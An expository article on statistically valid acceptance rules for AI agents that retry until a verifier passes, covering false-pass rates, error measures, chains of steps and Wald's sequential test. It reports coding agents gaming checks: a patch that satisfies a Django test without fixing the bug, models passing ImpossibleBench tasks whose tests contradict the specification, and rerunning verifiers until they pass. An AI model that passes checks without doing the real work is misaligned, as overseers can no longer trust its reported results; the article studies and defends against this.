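# Statistically valid acceptance rules for agents that retry until a verifier passes

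## The retry loop and the errors an acceptance rule can control

AI agents that write software or proofs mostly work in a retry loop. A language model proposes an output, called a candidate, and a verifier (such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge) examines it, which is called a check. If the candidate fails, the model tries again, usually after seeing the error message. A run is the whole sequence of candidates and checks on one task. It ends when the loop accepts a candidate or abstains, meaning it stops without accepting any. The acceptance rule determines whether the loop accepts, tries again or abstains.

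The simplest rule accepts the first candidate that passes the verifier. Verifiers sometimes pass wrong work, so under this rule every retry is another chance to accept something wrong. Sequential testing, the branch of statistics for analyzing data as they arrive, has rules whose error guarantees hold no matter how often one checks the data. Whether those rules apply to a retry loop depends first on which of several errors one wants to limit.

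### One bug, and what ends a run

The Python web framework Django had a bug in the object its commands use to print text. Calling the object's flush() method should have sent any waiting text out immediately, but it didn't flush the underlying stream. The official test for the fix writes "Working...", calls flush(), writes "OK", and checks that the underlying stream was flushed. An agent working on the bug edits the code, runs the test, reads any failure, and repeats until the test passes.

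Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave this bug to two open-weight models. Devstral Small 2 wrote a working flush(). Qwen3-Coder-30B put the flush call inside write() instead and left flush() unfixed. Both patches pass the project's own test for the bug, because its assertion holds if any flush happened at any point, and in the Qwen patch every write triggers one. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then called flush() alone, the Qwen patch failed. It also crashed on output objects that can write but have no flush method, which had worked before the patch. The Qwen patch is a false pass, meaning a wrong candidate that passes a check.

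Commercial coding agents run the same cycle. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session that starts from the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, gets three passes and writes a closing message. The loop ends when Claude replies without calling a tool. Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither cap is set by default.

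Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a /goal command for longer jobs, which keeps the agent working until a stated condition holds. In Claude Code, a separate, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". According to Anthropic, this model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what Claude has already put into the conversation. Codex can work for many hours and, according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. Codex also stops when it uses up its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), as Willison (2026) notes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*.

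*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual exits as a verified goal, a cap of typically 20 to 50 steps, a spent budget, a lack of progress and an unrecoverable error, and counts only the first as success. Figures on how often each one occurs are rare. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), 54% of runs with a limit of three rounds stopped at the limit and 46% on reaching their target. With six rounds, on a set of runs that mostly lacked expert-written skills, the limit ended 76%. (The study books a target reached in the last round under the limit, so the success shares are a little low.)

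Agents also sometimes keep working after a pass. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of the runs the model then submitted the patch it already had.

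A simple definition of the retry loop is enough for the statistics. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a loop as a worker, a gate that the worker cannot modify, and a budget. The loop stops when the work first passes the gate or when the budget runs out.

### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may lead us to reject. For an acceptance rule, the natural null hypothesis is that the candidate is wrong, and the rule accepts the candidate only when there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. Accepting a wrong candidate is therefore a false positive, or Type I error.

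A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis, here that the patch is wrong, were true. Suppose that a wrong patch passes each randomly generated test with probability at most q = 0.8, independently of the others. It then passes 20 out of 20 tests with probability at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, which is the p-value for a patch that passes all 20. In general, when the null hypothesis is true, a p-value must fall at or below any threshold u with probability at most u. Someone who accepts a patch whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore accepts a wrong patch with probability at most 5%, provided that they fix the number of tests in advance and compute the p-value only once.

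A retry loop checks results repeatedly, and when it stops depends on the results so far. A stopping time is a rule for stopping that uses only what has already been observed. "Stop at the first pass" is a stopping time, and so is "stop when the same patch has passed twice", a rule that Yang and colleagues study. Their benchmark policy of stopping at the first patch that also passes the hidden tests is not a stopping time for the agent, because the agent has no access to those tests.

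The history of a run is everything up to a given point: the task, the earlier candidates and their verdicts. A probability conditional on the history is the probability of the next event given that history, and it can differ a lot from the average probability. A wrong patch might pass 5% of the time on average, but far more often on the fifth attempt, after the agent has learned from four error messages which inputs the tests use.

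*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives some evidence on the size of this effect. It alters coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification, which makes every pass a false one. Averaged over the 2025 models in its comparison, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the share of such tasks passed from 33% to 38% on one version of the benchmark. That rise combines the effect of feedback with the effect of more tries, so it does not isolate the conditional probability. A guarantee for a retry loop needs a bound on that probability that holds for any history of earlier attempts.

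The last term is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of a set of items stays the same when their order changes. If the verifier's scores for 99 past failures and one new failure are exchangeable, and there are no ties, the new score is the highest of the hundred with probability exactly 1/100. This requires no other assumption about how the scores arise. There is little reason to expect exchangeability among an agent's scores when it rewrites its patch after reading four verdicts, since its fifth score comes from a different process than its first.

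### Four ways to count errors

An agent works on 1,000 bug reports like the Django one, with numbers invented for convenience. It can solve 800 of them, and each candidate patch for those is correct with probability one half. It never produces a correct patch for the other 200. Correct patches always pass the verifier, and wrong ones pass with probability 5%, independently of one another. The loop accepts the first patch that passes and abstains after five failures.

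On a solvable task, each round has a 0.5 probability of accepting a correct patch and a 0.025 probability of accepting a wrong one. Over five rounds, the loop accepts a correct patch on 92.9% of solvable tasks, accepts a wrong one on 4.6%, and abstains on 2.4%. On an unsolvable task, it accepts a wrong patch with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Across 800 solvable and 200 unsolvable tasks, it accepts about 743 correct patches and 82 wrong ones. The second column of figures below repeats the calculation for 200 solvable and 800 unsolvable tasks.

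| Error measure | 200 of 1,000 tasks unsolvable | 800 of 1,000 tasks unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A wrong candidate passes the verifier | 5% | 5% |
| (b) A run ends with a wrong candidate accepted | 8.2% | 19.0% |
| (c) An accepted output is wrong | 10.0% | 50.6% |
| (d) The loop accepts something on an unsolvable task | 22.6% | 22.6% |

Measure (a), the false-pass rate f, matters most to whoever builds the verifier. It depends on the source of the wrong candidates as well as on the verifier. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work and recorded no false passes, but they had already used the same collection to repair the gates. When they froze the gates and damaged the work in new ways, 23.3% of the damaged pieces passed. The source also matters for the Django test, which has no random element, so the Qwen patch passes it every time. A false-pass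 rate of 5% can then only mean that 5% of the wrong patches this agent writes are of a kind the test misses.

Someone who deploys accepted patches without review cares about (b), the probability of false acceptance, because each run is one chance for damage. An error budget α caps this probability.

Someone who receives the accepted work and has to decide how far to trust it wants (c). Yang and colleagues report something close to it for agents that stop at the first pass. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. The value of (c) also depends on what counts as wrong. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, though their decisions to merge depend on more than correctness. Measure (c)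 is hard to guarantee because it changes with the mix of tasks. In the table, it rises from 10% to over 50% while the verifier, the agent's skill on solvable tasks and the acceptance rule stay the same.

Measure (d) matters when an agent is given unsorted tasks, some of them badly specified or too hard. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, make it the main target of their release rule. They call a task infeasible if it is beyond the particular combination of generator and verifier, so a better model can make the same task feasible. *ImpossibleBench* measures (d) directly, since no solution to its altered tasks should be accepted. GPT-5, a model from 2025, passed 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests that were built from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs.

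A ceiling on (b) that holds for every single task is also a ceiling on (d), because on an unsolvable task every acceptance is false. The reverse fails. In the first column of the table, 37 of the 82 false acceptances happen on tasks that the agent could have solved, had the loop gone on. Cho and Sun connect (c) and (d) with a bound. Let π be the share of unsolvable tasks, d the ceiling on (d), r the probability of accepting anything on a solvable task, and w the share of those acceptances that are wrong. Then

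(c) ≤ w + (1 − w) · πd / (πd + (1 − π)r).

With the invented numbers, w is 4.8% and the bound is 10.0%, as in the table. Lowering d to 5% without changing r or w would reduce the bound only to 6.0%, most of which would come from w. If a rule controls only (d), premature acceptance on solvable tasks depends on the quality of the agent and the verifier.

### The price of never being wrong

For a loop that always abstains, (b) and (d) are both zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point about a gate that rejects everything, which has a false-accept rate of zero but is worthless. So a rule needs a second score, the probability of accepting correct work, which corresponds to statistical power. In the example, this probability is 92.9% on solvable tasks.

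Real verifiers also reject correct work, perhaps more often than they pass wrong work. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 verifier defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. False rejections do not invalidate an upper bound on (b), but they use up retries and cause abstentions on tasks the agent had solved.

The value of abstaining depends on the penalty for a mistake. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) scores a correct acceptance as 1, a false one as minus some penalty, and no answer as 0. With a penalty of 4, the loop above gains about 414 points on the first mix of tasks and loses about 575 on the second, where abstaining from every task would be better. The paper reports a similar result with real models on short programming problems, where the best number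 of attempts is zero if the penalty is high enough, even when computing is free.

A stricter rule is safer but usually requires more candidates, more checks and more time. Yang and colleagues measured part of this tradeoff for Qwen3.6-27B. Compared with letting the agent run until it stopped on its own, stopping at the first pass reduced cost by 24–31% and lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a replication on 386 new runs, waiting for a second pass on the same patch reduced cost by 22.8% and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point, but the replication was too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

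Letting agents quit can also help. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a task as faulty and stop, GPT-5's rate of false passes on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so we can't rely on agents to abstain on their own.

### Many checks of one candidate, or one check of many

Suppose again that a wrong patch passes a random test with probability 0.8, and that the loop can run 20 tests. If it runs all 20 on one wrong patch and requires every test to pass, it accepts the patch with probability 1.2%. If it instead runs one test on each of up to 20 wrong patches and accepts the first that passes, it will almost certainly accept a wrong patch (probability 1 − 0.2²⁰). The first rule accumulates evidence about a single null hypothesis, while the second gives each of 20 null hypotheses one weak test, and any single pass causes a false acceptance.

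The distinction is easy to lose in practice, because a log of 19 failures and a pass looks much the same whether the agent tried 20 candidates or checked one candidate 20 times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every rerun of an unreliable verifier as a new verification of the same version of the work, so that the record shows how many attempts a pass required. It considers rerunning legitimate after an infrastructure fault, but calls rerunning a deterministic verifier "score-shopping". Repeating a check on one candidate until it passes is no better than trying many candidates, because only the favourable verdict counts and the others are discarded.

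Repeated passes also do not always add evidence. The rule of two passes on the same patch would accept the faulty Django patch, because a deterministic test returns the same verdict both times. Further checks of one candidate add information only if their content is new. The strongest guarantees require fresh checks, whose random content is drawn after the candidate is fixed and which the agent has not seen.

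Most loops that check carefully do both, running several checks on a candidate, dropping it, and starting again with the next. Keeping (b) below a ceiling then requires a test for each candidate that stays valid however long the checking continues, which e-processes provide. It also requires a way to divide the error budget among a number of candidates not known in advance.

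## How retries multiply a verifier's mistakes

### When every candidate is wrong

In the earlier example, five tries at an unsolvable task led to a false acceptance with probability 22.6%. For the general formula, suppose that the verifier passes each wrong candidate with probability f, independently of the others. It then rejects n candidates in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of a false acceptance within n tries is

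1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.05, this probability is 5% for one try, 40% for 10 tries and 99% for 100. It first exceeds 50% at the 14th try.

Current verifiers differ widely in f. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether an agent had completed a web task. Of the 99 failed outcomes among its test cases, programs written by a model accepted 3.5% on average, and direct judgments by a model accepted 31.7%. If those rates held at every try, ten tries at an impossible task would end in a false acceptance with probability 30% for the programs and 98% for the judgments.

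To keep this probability within an error budget α over n tries, the verifier's false-pass rate f must be at most 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is slightly more than α/n. For a 5% budget, the limit is about 0.5% for 10 tries and 0.05% for 100. A false-pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who give the same formula, call the retry budget an unreported confounder, because a team that allows one attempt and a team that allows ten can publish identical-looking certificates for the same agent and gate. At the 23.3% false-pass rate they measured on frozen gates, five independent tries would raise the probability of a false pass to 73%.

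The formula applies to each task's own false-pass rate, and using an average over tasks can be misleading. Suppose the average is 5% because one task in ten has f = 0.5 and the other nine have f = 0. Ten tries then lead to a false acceptance on 10% of the tasks, not the 40% that the formula gives for the average rate, and further tries add almost nothing. But on the tasks with weak tests, a false acceptance is nearly certain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and run against the tests that contestants can see. The false-pass rate was zero on most tasks and sometimes large on the rest. Whenever f varies between tasks, putting its average into the formula overstates the average risk and understates the risk on the worst tasks.

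### Why a fixed verifier cannot support unlimited retries

The formula assumes independence, but its limit doesn't depend on it. Let c_k be a lower bound on the probability that the k-th wrong candidate passes, given any history in which the earlier ones all failed. A run that has survived k − 1 tries then survives the next with probability at most 1 − c_k. Multiplying these bounds gives

P(no false acceptance in n tries) ≤ (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − c_n) ≤ e^−(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n).

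The second inequality holds because 1 − x is never more than e^−x. If the sum of the c_k grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, and the loop eventually accepts a wrong candidate with probability 1.

With a fixed verifier and an agent that keeps producing new wrong candidates, each try has at least some constant positive probability of a false pass, so the sum of these probabilities over all tries is infinite. Making the verifier stricter over time may not be enough. If the probability at the k-th try is 0.05/k, the sum 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) still diverges, although it takes more than 500,000 tries for a false acceptance to become more likely than not. If the probability at the k-th try is at most 0.05/k², the sum is at most about 0.082. The probability of ever accepting a wrong candidate is then at most about 8.2%, because the probability that at least one of several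 events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. A loop with no cap on retries must therefore become stricter fast enough to keep this sum finite, for example through an error budget that shrinks with each candidate.

The chance that a retry produces a false pass depends on the agent as well as the verifier. An agent that resubmits the same patch to a deterministic test gets the same rejection every time, so c_k is zero after the first failure. Agents that read error messages usually try something else. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the false-pass rate to rise with each attempt as the agent learns from rejections, but they did not have enough data to test this. If they are right, the formula with a constant f underestimates the chance of a false pass.

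### When some candidates are correct

On a task that the agent can solve, a correct candidate may get through before a wrong one does. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct and s the probability that a correct candidate passes, and suppose that all tries are independent and follow the same probabilities. Each try then has three possible outcomes:

- The loop accepts a correct candidate, with probability ps.
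- It accepts a wrong one, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It rejects the candidate, with probability r = 1 − ps − (1 − p)f.

To accept a wrong candidate at try k, the loop must first reject k − 1 candidates, so this happens with probability rᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)f. Adding up the first n tries gives

P(false acceptance within n tries) = (1 − p)f × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

The probability of accepting anything within n tries is 1 − rⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that an accepted candidate is wrong:

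P(wrong, given accepted) = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + ps).

The result does not depend on the number of tries. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives it in this way for single steps of a reasoning chain, and Iyengar proves that it also holds for a system that draws all its candidates first and then submits one of the passing candidates at random.

With p = 0.5, f = 0.05 and s = 0.9, one in 19 accepted outputs (5.3%) is wrong, however many tries the loop allows. More tries turn abstentions into acceptances without changing this share. The probability that a run ends in a false acceptance still rises with n, but it levels off at 5.3% because a correct candidate usually passes first. When p = 0, every accepted output is wrong, which agrees with the earlier result for impossible tasks.

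So a fixed verifier can support unlimited retries on tasks that the agent is good at. With f = 0.05 and s = 0.9, the probability of a false acceptance stays below 5% for any number of retries if p is at least about 51%. With f = 0.005, a p of about 9.5% is enough. But the agent's chance of solving a new task is usually unknown, and if p = 0, no positive f keeps the probability below 5% under unlimited retries.

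The odds that an accepted output is wrong are (1 − p)/p × f/s, so the verifier affects them only through the ratio f/s. False rejections therefore make accepted outputs less reliable. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.45 in the example, the wrong share rises from 5.3% to 10%, because the loop discards correct candidates and gives wrong ones more chances. In *AgentProofBench*, the checking programs accepted only 77.8% of successful outcomes, while the direct judgments accepted 98.6%. But the programs had a much lower f/s, so at p = 0.5 the wrong share would be 4.3% with the programs and 24% with the judgments.

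The ratio also shows the harm in rerunning an unreliable verifier until it passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that this practice fills the accepted work with candidates that passed by luck. If the runs are independent and the loop allows up to three per candidate, s rises from 90% to 99.9%, but f rises from 5% to 14.3%, and the wrong share at p = 0.5 rises from 5.3% to 12.5%.

### A workload of solvable and impossible tasks

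Most workloads contain some tasks the agent can solve and some it can't. In SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, Iyengar counted 26 issues out of 500 that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved. In a more extreme example, half of 1,000 tasks have p = 0.5, the other half have p = 0, and the verifier has f = 0.05 and s = 0.9 on every task.

| Tries allowed | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
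|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 38 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 405 | 94 | 18.8% |
| 5 | 455 | 138 | 23.3% |
| 10 | 473 | 227 | 32.4% |
| 100 | 474 | 523 | 52.5% |
| No limit | 474 | 526 | 52.6% |

Among the solvable tasks, 5.3% of acceptances are wrong in every row, which matches the formula. The overall share of wrong acceptances rises because the solvable tasks finish early, so most of the later acceptances come from impossible tasks. After five rejections, the probability that the task is impossible has risen from 50% to 95%, and an acceptance on the sixth try is wrong 69% of the time. Raising the cap from 10 tries to 100 adds about one correct output and 296 wrong ones.

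The two formulas are therefore consistent. Retries leave the reliability of accepted outputs unchanged for a single task with fixed p, but lower it for a mixture of tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a similar point about using a verifier to select training data. Its formula for the share of wrong solutions does not contain the number of samples, but a large sampling budget still lets more wrong solutions into the data because solutions with a very low pass rate get more chances to pass.

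The best cap on tries depends on the penalty for a false acceptance. With a correct acceptance still scored 1 and an abstention 0, the best cap in this example is four tries if the penalty is 1, three if it is 2, and one if it is 4. If the penalty is 8, it is better to abstain without trying. These caps maximize the average score over a known mixture of tasks, but they don't bound the error on any one task.

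### Experiments with programming problems

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sample is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The study counted any patch that passed the project's tests as a solution. Where no such tests existed, the selection methods studied missed most of the gain. On a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the best result from majority voting or a learned scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

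Stroebl and colleagues then studied what happens when the tests are imperfect. As the verifier, they used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with a few tests each. They used extended versions of both collections, with many more tests, as the truth. They drew at least 200 samples per problem and model on HumanEval (1,000 for the weakest model) and 50 on MBPP. In one typical false pass, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

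Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. This limits the accuracy that retries can reach. If 85% of a weak model's passing solutions are correct and a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first try, no number of retries lets the weak model catch up. Several of the models tested could not match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy, however many times they retried. The effect was strongest on problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed, and on 128 of the 321 from MBPP, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct.

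To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each model's 200 samples 1,000 times and recorded the first passing solution each time. When the penalty for a false acceptance was four times the reward for a correct one, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The share of wrong solutions among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, which they attribute to the mixture effect, since most problems were either easy or very hard for a given model. They also fitted a model with two types of task to Llama 3.1 8B. In this fit, 58% of tasks are easy and solved 87% of the time, 42% are hard and solved 13% of the time, and the tests pass a quarter of wrong solutions. The best cap under this fit is at most three attempts for penalties of 0.7, 1 and 2 times the reward. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models,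 the share of wrong solutions rose much more slowly, so the best caps were far higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this difference.

Iyengar describes one result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' work, but it measures a different quantity. Stroebl and colleagues report the probability that a passing solution is wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar reports f, the probability that a wrong solution passes, which rises as models get stronger. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the rank correlation between accuracy and f across 17 models was 0.97. Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval and MBPP samples that Stroebl and colleagues released, but also found the same ordering for three models on CodeContests.

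Both results can be true, as an example with invented accuracies shows. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015, a strong one is right 85% of the time with f = 0.31, and all correct solutions pass. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. But if f is the same on every task, the chance of a false acceptance within ten tries at an impossible task is 14% for the weak model and 98% for the strong one. The strong model makes fewer errors, but a fixed set of tests is less likely to catch them. Putting a better model in a loop can therefore increase false acceptances on tasks it still can't solve, even though most outputs improve. The models in this comparison are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't apply to current agents.

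Resetting the passing threshold for each model can correct for part of this, but only if the verifier gives a score instead of a pass/fail verdict. Iyengar used 19 learned scoring models to compare wrong answers to mathematics problems from a large and a small Llama 3.1 model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce.

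With scores, a system can also draw many candidates and submit the highest-scoring one. The ceiling is then the accuracy of the top-scoring candidates, which may be higher or lower than the average accuracy of those that pass. On one set of mathematics problems, this method reached 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

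### Chains of steps

Many agents work through a chain of steps in which each accepted result becomes the input to the next. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what reliability costs in such a chain. In their Theorem 5, the agent retries each step until a candidate passes all of t checks. The checks are independent once we know whether the candidate is correct. A correct candidate then passes all of them with probability sᵗ and a wrong one with probability fᵗ. The same calculation as before gives

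q = (1 − p)fᵗ / ((1 − p)fᵗ + psᵗ)

for the probability that an accepted step is wrong, and 1 / ((1 − p)fᵗ + psᵗ) for the expected number of tries per step. If every step follows the same probabilities, a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most nq. This has the same form as the formula for impossible tasks, with the number of steps in place of the number of tries.

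With p = 0.5, f = 0.05 and s = 0.9, a chain of 20 steps works out as follows.

| Checks per candidate | Wrong share of accepted steps | Tries per step | Chain contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.1 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.31% | 2.5 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.017% | 2.7 | 0.34% |

Each extra check multiplies the odds of an error by f/s, so it helps only if wrong candidates pass less often than correct ones. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a related result for majority votes. If single checks favor the right verdict by a fixed margin, enough independent checks of one answer make the majority's error rate as small as desired.

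How many more tries the agent needs when checks are added depends mostly on how often the verifier rejects correct candidates. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and may fail with probability at most 10%. Three checks per candidate are enough whether a correct candidate passes each check with probability s = 0.9 or s = 0.5. But the agent needs about 2.7 tries per step in the first case and 16 in the second, because at s = 0.5 a correct candidate passes all three checks only one time in eight.

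A corollary covers loops that stop after a fixed number of tries and keep the last candidate even if the verifier rejected it. With one check and three tries, such a loop ends a step with a wrong result 17.6% of the time. If the loop abstains instead of keeping a rejected candidate, that rate falls to 4.5%, so most of the errors come from keeping rejected candidates.

Some loops ask the agent to repair rejected steps, and the agent may break a correct step that the verifier wrongly flagged. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models this with a verifier that flags a share of the wrong steps and some correct ones. Verification improves a step only if the probability of repairing a wrong one exceeds the probability of breaking a correct one. Without verification, ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time.

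Zhao and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, but mostly not the part about imperfect verifiers. Their main reliability experiment used chains of 16 arithmetic steps on numbers of up to 16 digits, on which the model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. They predicted that 45% of unchecked chains would be correct, and 51 of 100 were. They then had a program check every k steps and send the agent back to the last checkpoint if it found an error. If ε is the error rate per step and c is the price of a check in model calls, the expected cost of a chain of n steps is

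(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^−k,

because each attempt at a segment costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. Frequent checks waste money on checking, while rare ones waste it on redoing long segments. Using only the calibration data, the authors' rule chose a check every four steps. On 100 new chains this policy failed once and cost the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain, exactly as predicted. The program composed the arithmetic of each segment exactly, so these results support the checkpoint formula and leave Theorem 5 largely untested.

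A second experiment used a model as the verifier. GPT-6 Astra worked through 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. It got every step right in all 70 chains when it saw only what each step needed and a verifier accepted or rejected each answer. It got every step right in 65 chains when it worked step by step with the full history and no verifier, and in 64 when it solved the whole chain in one call. The prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

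The measurements also contradict two assumptions behind the simple formulas. GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, so a single p did not fit the data. The verifier's error rate also varied between candidates, and it differed between the model's own mistakes and deliberately planted ones. A corollary in the paper allows for this by giving each candidate its own probability of passing. If one wrong candidate in 20 always passes and the other 19 never do, f is still 5%, but a second check catches no more wrong candidates and rejects some more correct ones. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.9, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong then rises from 5.3% to 5.8%. The difference between natural and planted mistakes also makes f harder to measure, because a rate measured on deliberately damaged work may not hold for an agent's own errors.

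## Checking one candidate until the evidence suffices: Wald's test and e-processes

The analysis of chains used the same number of checks for every candidate, which is wasteful because two quick failures may be enough to drop one candidate while another needs a dozen checks. A loop could instead check each candidate until the results are clear. But this means using the results so far to determine, after every check, whether to continue, and ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee when used this way.

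### Testing after every observation

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much of the guarantee is lost when a true null hypothesis is tested at the 5% level after every new observation. They worked out the probability that at least one of the tests rejects it. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) gives some of their figures.

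| Observations, with a test after each | False rejection, pass/fail data | False rejection, normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The pass/fail column is for a fair coin tested for bias in either direction. Its figures are lower because a few tosses can't produce an extreme enough result, and even five heads in a row do not reach the 5% level. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the coin calculation with 10,000 simulated sequences and found a false rejection within 150 tosses in 26% of them, or 6.6% when testing at the stricter 1% level. With no limit on the number of observations, the probability of a false rejection rises to 100% at any fixed level, because random fluctuations eventually produce a result that looks significant.

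Statisticians have known about this since at least the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in studies of extrasensory perception. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes a later name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

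The same mistake can occur when a retry loop checks a single candidate repeatedly. Suppose a wrong candidate passes each check with probability 40%, and the loop computes a p-value after every check and accepts as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less. The loop would then accept after four straight passes (p = 0.026) or five passes out of six (p = 0.041). Within 20 checks, it accepts a wrong candidate 10.3% of the time, about twice the intended 5%.

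One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. In 1974, McPherson published a table for doctors of the significance levels this requires. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that for ten tests of accumulating data, a level of 1.07% at each keeps the overall error at 5%. But a loop often has no planned number of checks.

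### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a test that does not fix the number of observations in advance. According to Ludbrook, he could publish it only after the war because it had been kept secret as an economical way to test munitions. The test compares two hypotheses. Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate is wrong and passes each check with probability q, and the alternative is that it is correct and passes each check with probability s.

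The test keeps a running number, the likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(results so far, if correct) / P(results so far, if wrong).

The likelihood ratio Λ starts at 1. If the checks are independent once we know whether the candidate is correct, each pass multiplies Λ by s/q and each failure multiplies it by (1 − s)/(1 − q). The loop accepts the candidate when Λ reaches an upper threshold B, drops it when Λ falls to a lower threshold A, and otherwise runs another check.

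Setting B = 1/α limits the probability of accepting a wrong candidate to α. To see why, take any sequence of results that ends with Λ reaching B for the first time. By the definition of Λ, this sequence is at least B times as probable for a correct candidate as for a wrong one. Adding up all such sequences gives

P(Λ reaches B, if correct) ≥ B × P(Λ reaches B, if wrong).

The left side is a probability, so it is at most 1. A wrong candidate therefore reaches B with probability at most 1/B = α, however many checks the loop runs. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of course notes from MIT, proves the bound this way. By the same argument with the hypotheses swapped, a correct candidate falls to A with probability at most A. The loop can set A = β to reject correct work with probability at most β.

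Wald used slightly different thresholds, (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). These would give exactly the intended error rates if Λ always landed on a threshold, but it usually jumps past, which is called overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's thresholds then guarantee only that the two error rates add up to at most α + β, so either one can exceed its target. At least two software packages have used Wald's thresholds. A loop that needs a firm limit on false acceptance should use 1/α instead of (1 − β)/α.

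### A noisy check, worked through

Suppose a noisy check passes correct candidates 90% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. The loop should accept a wrong candidate with probability at most 1% and reject a correct one with probability at most 5%, so the acceptance threshold is 100 and the rejection threshold is 0.05.

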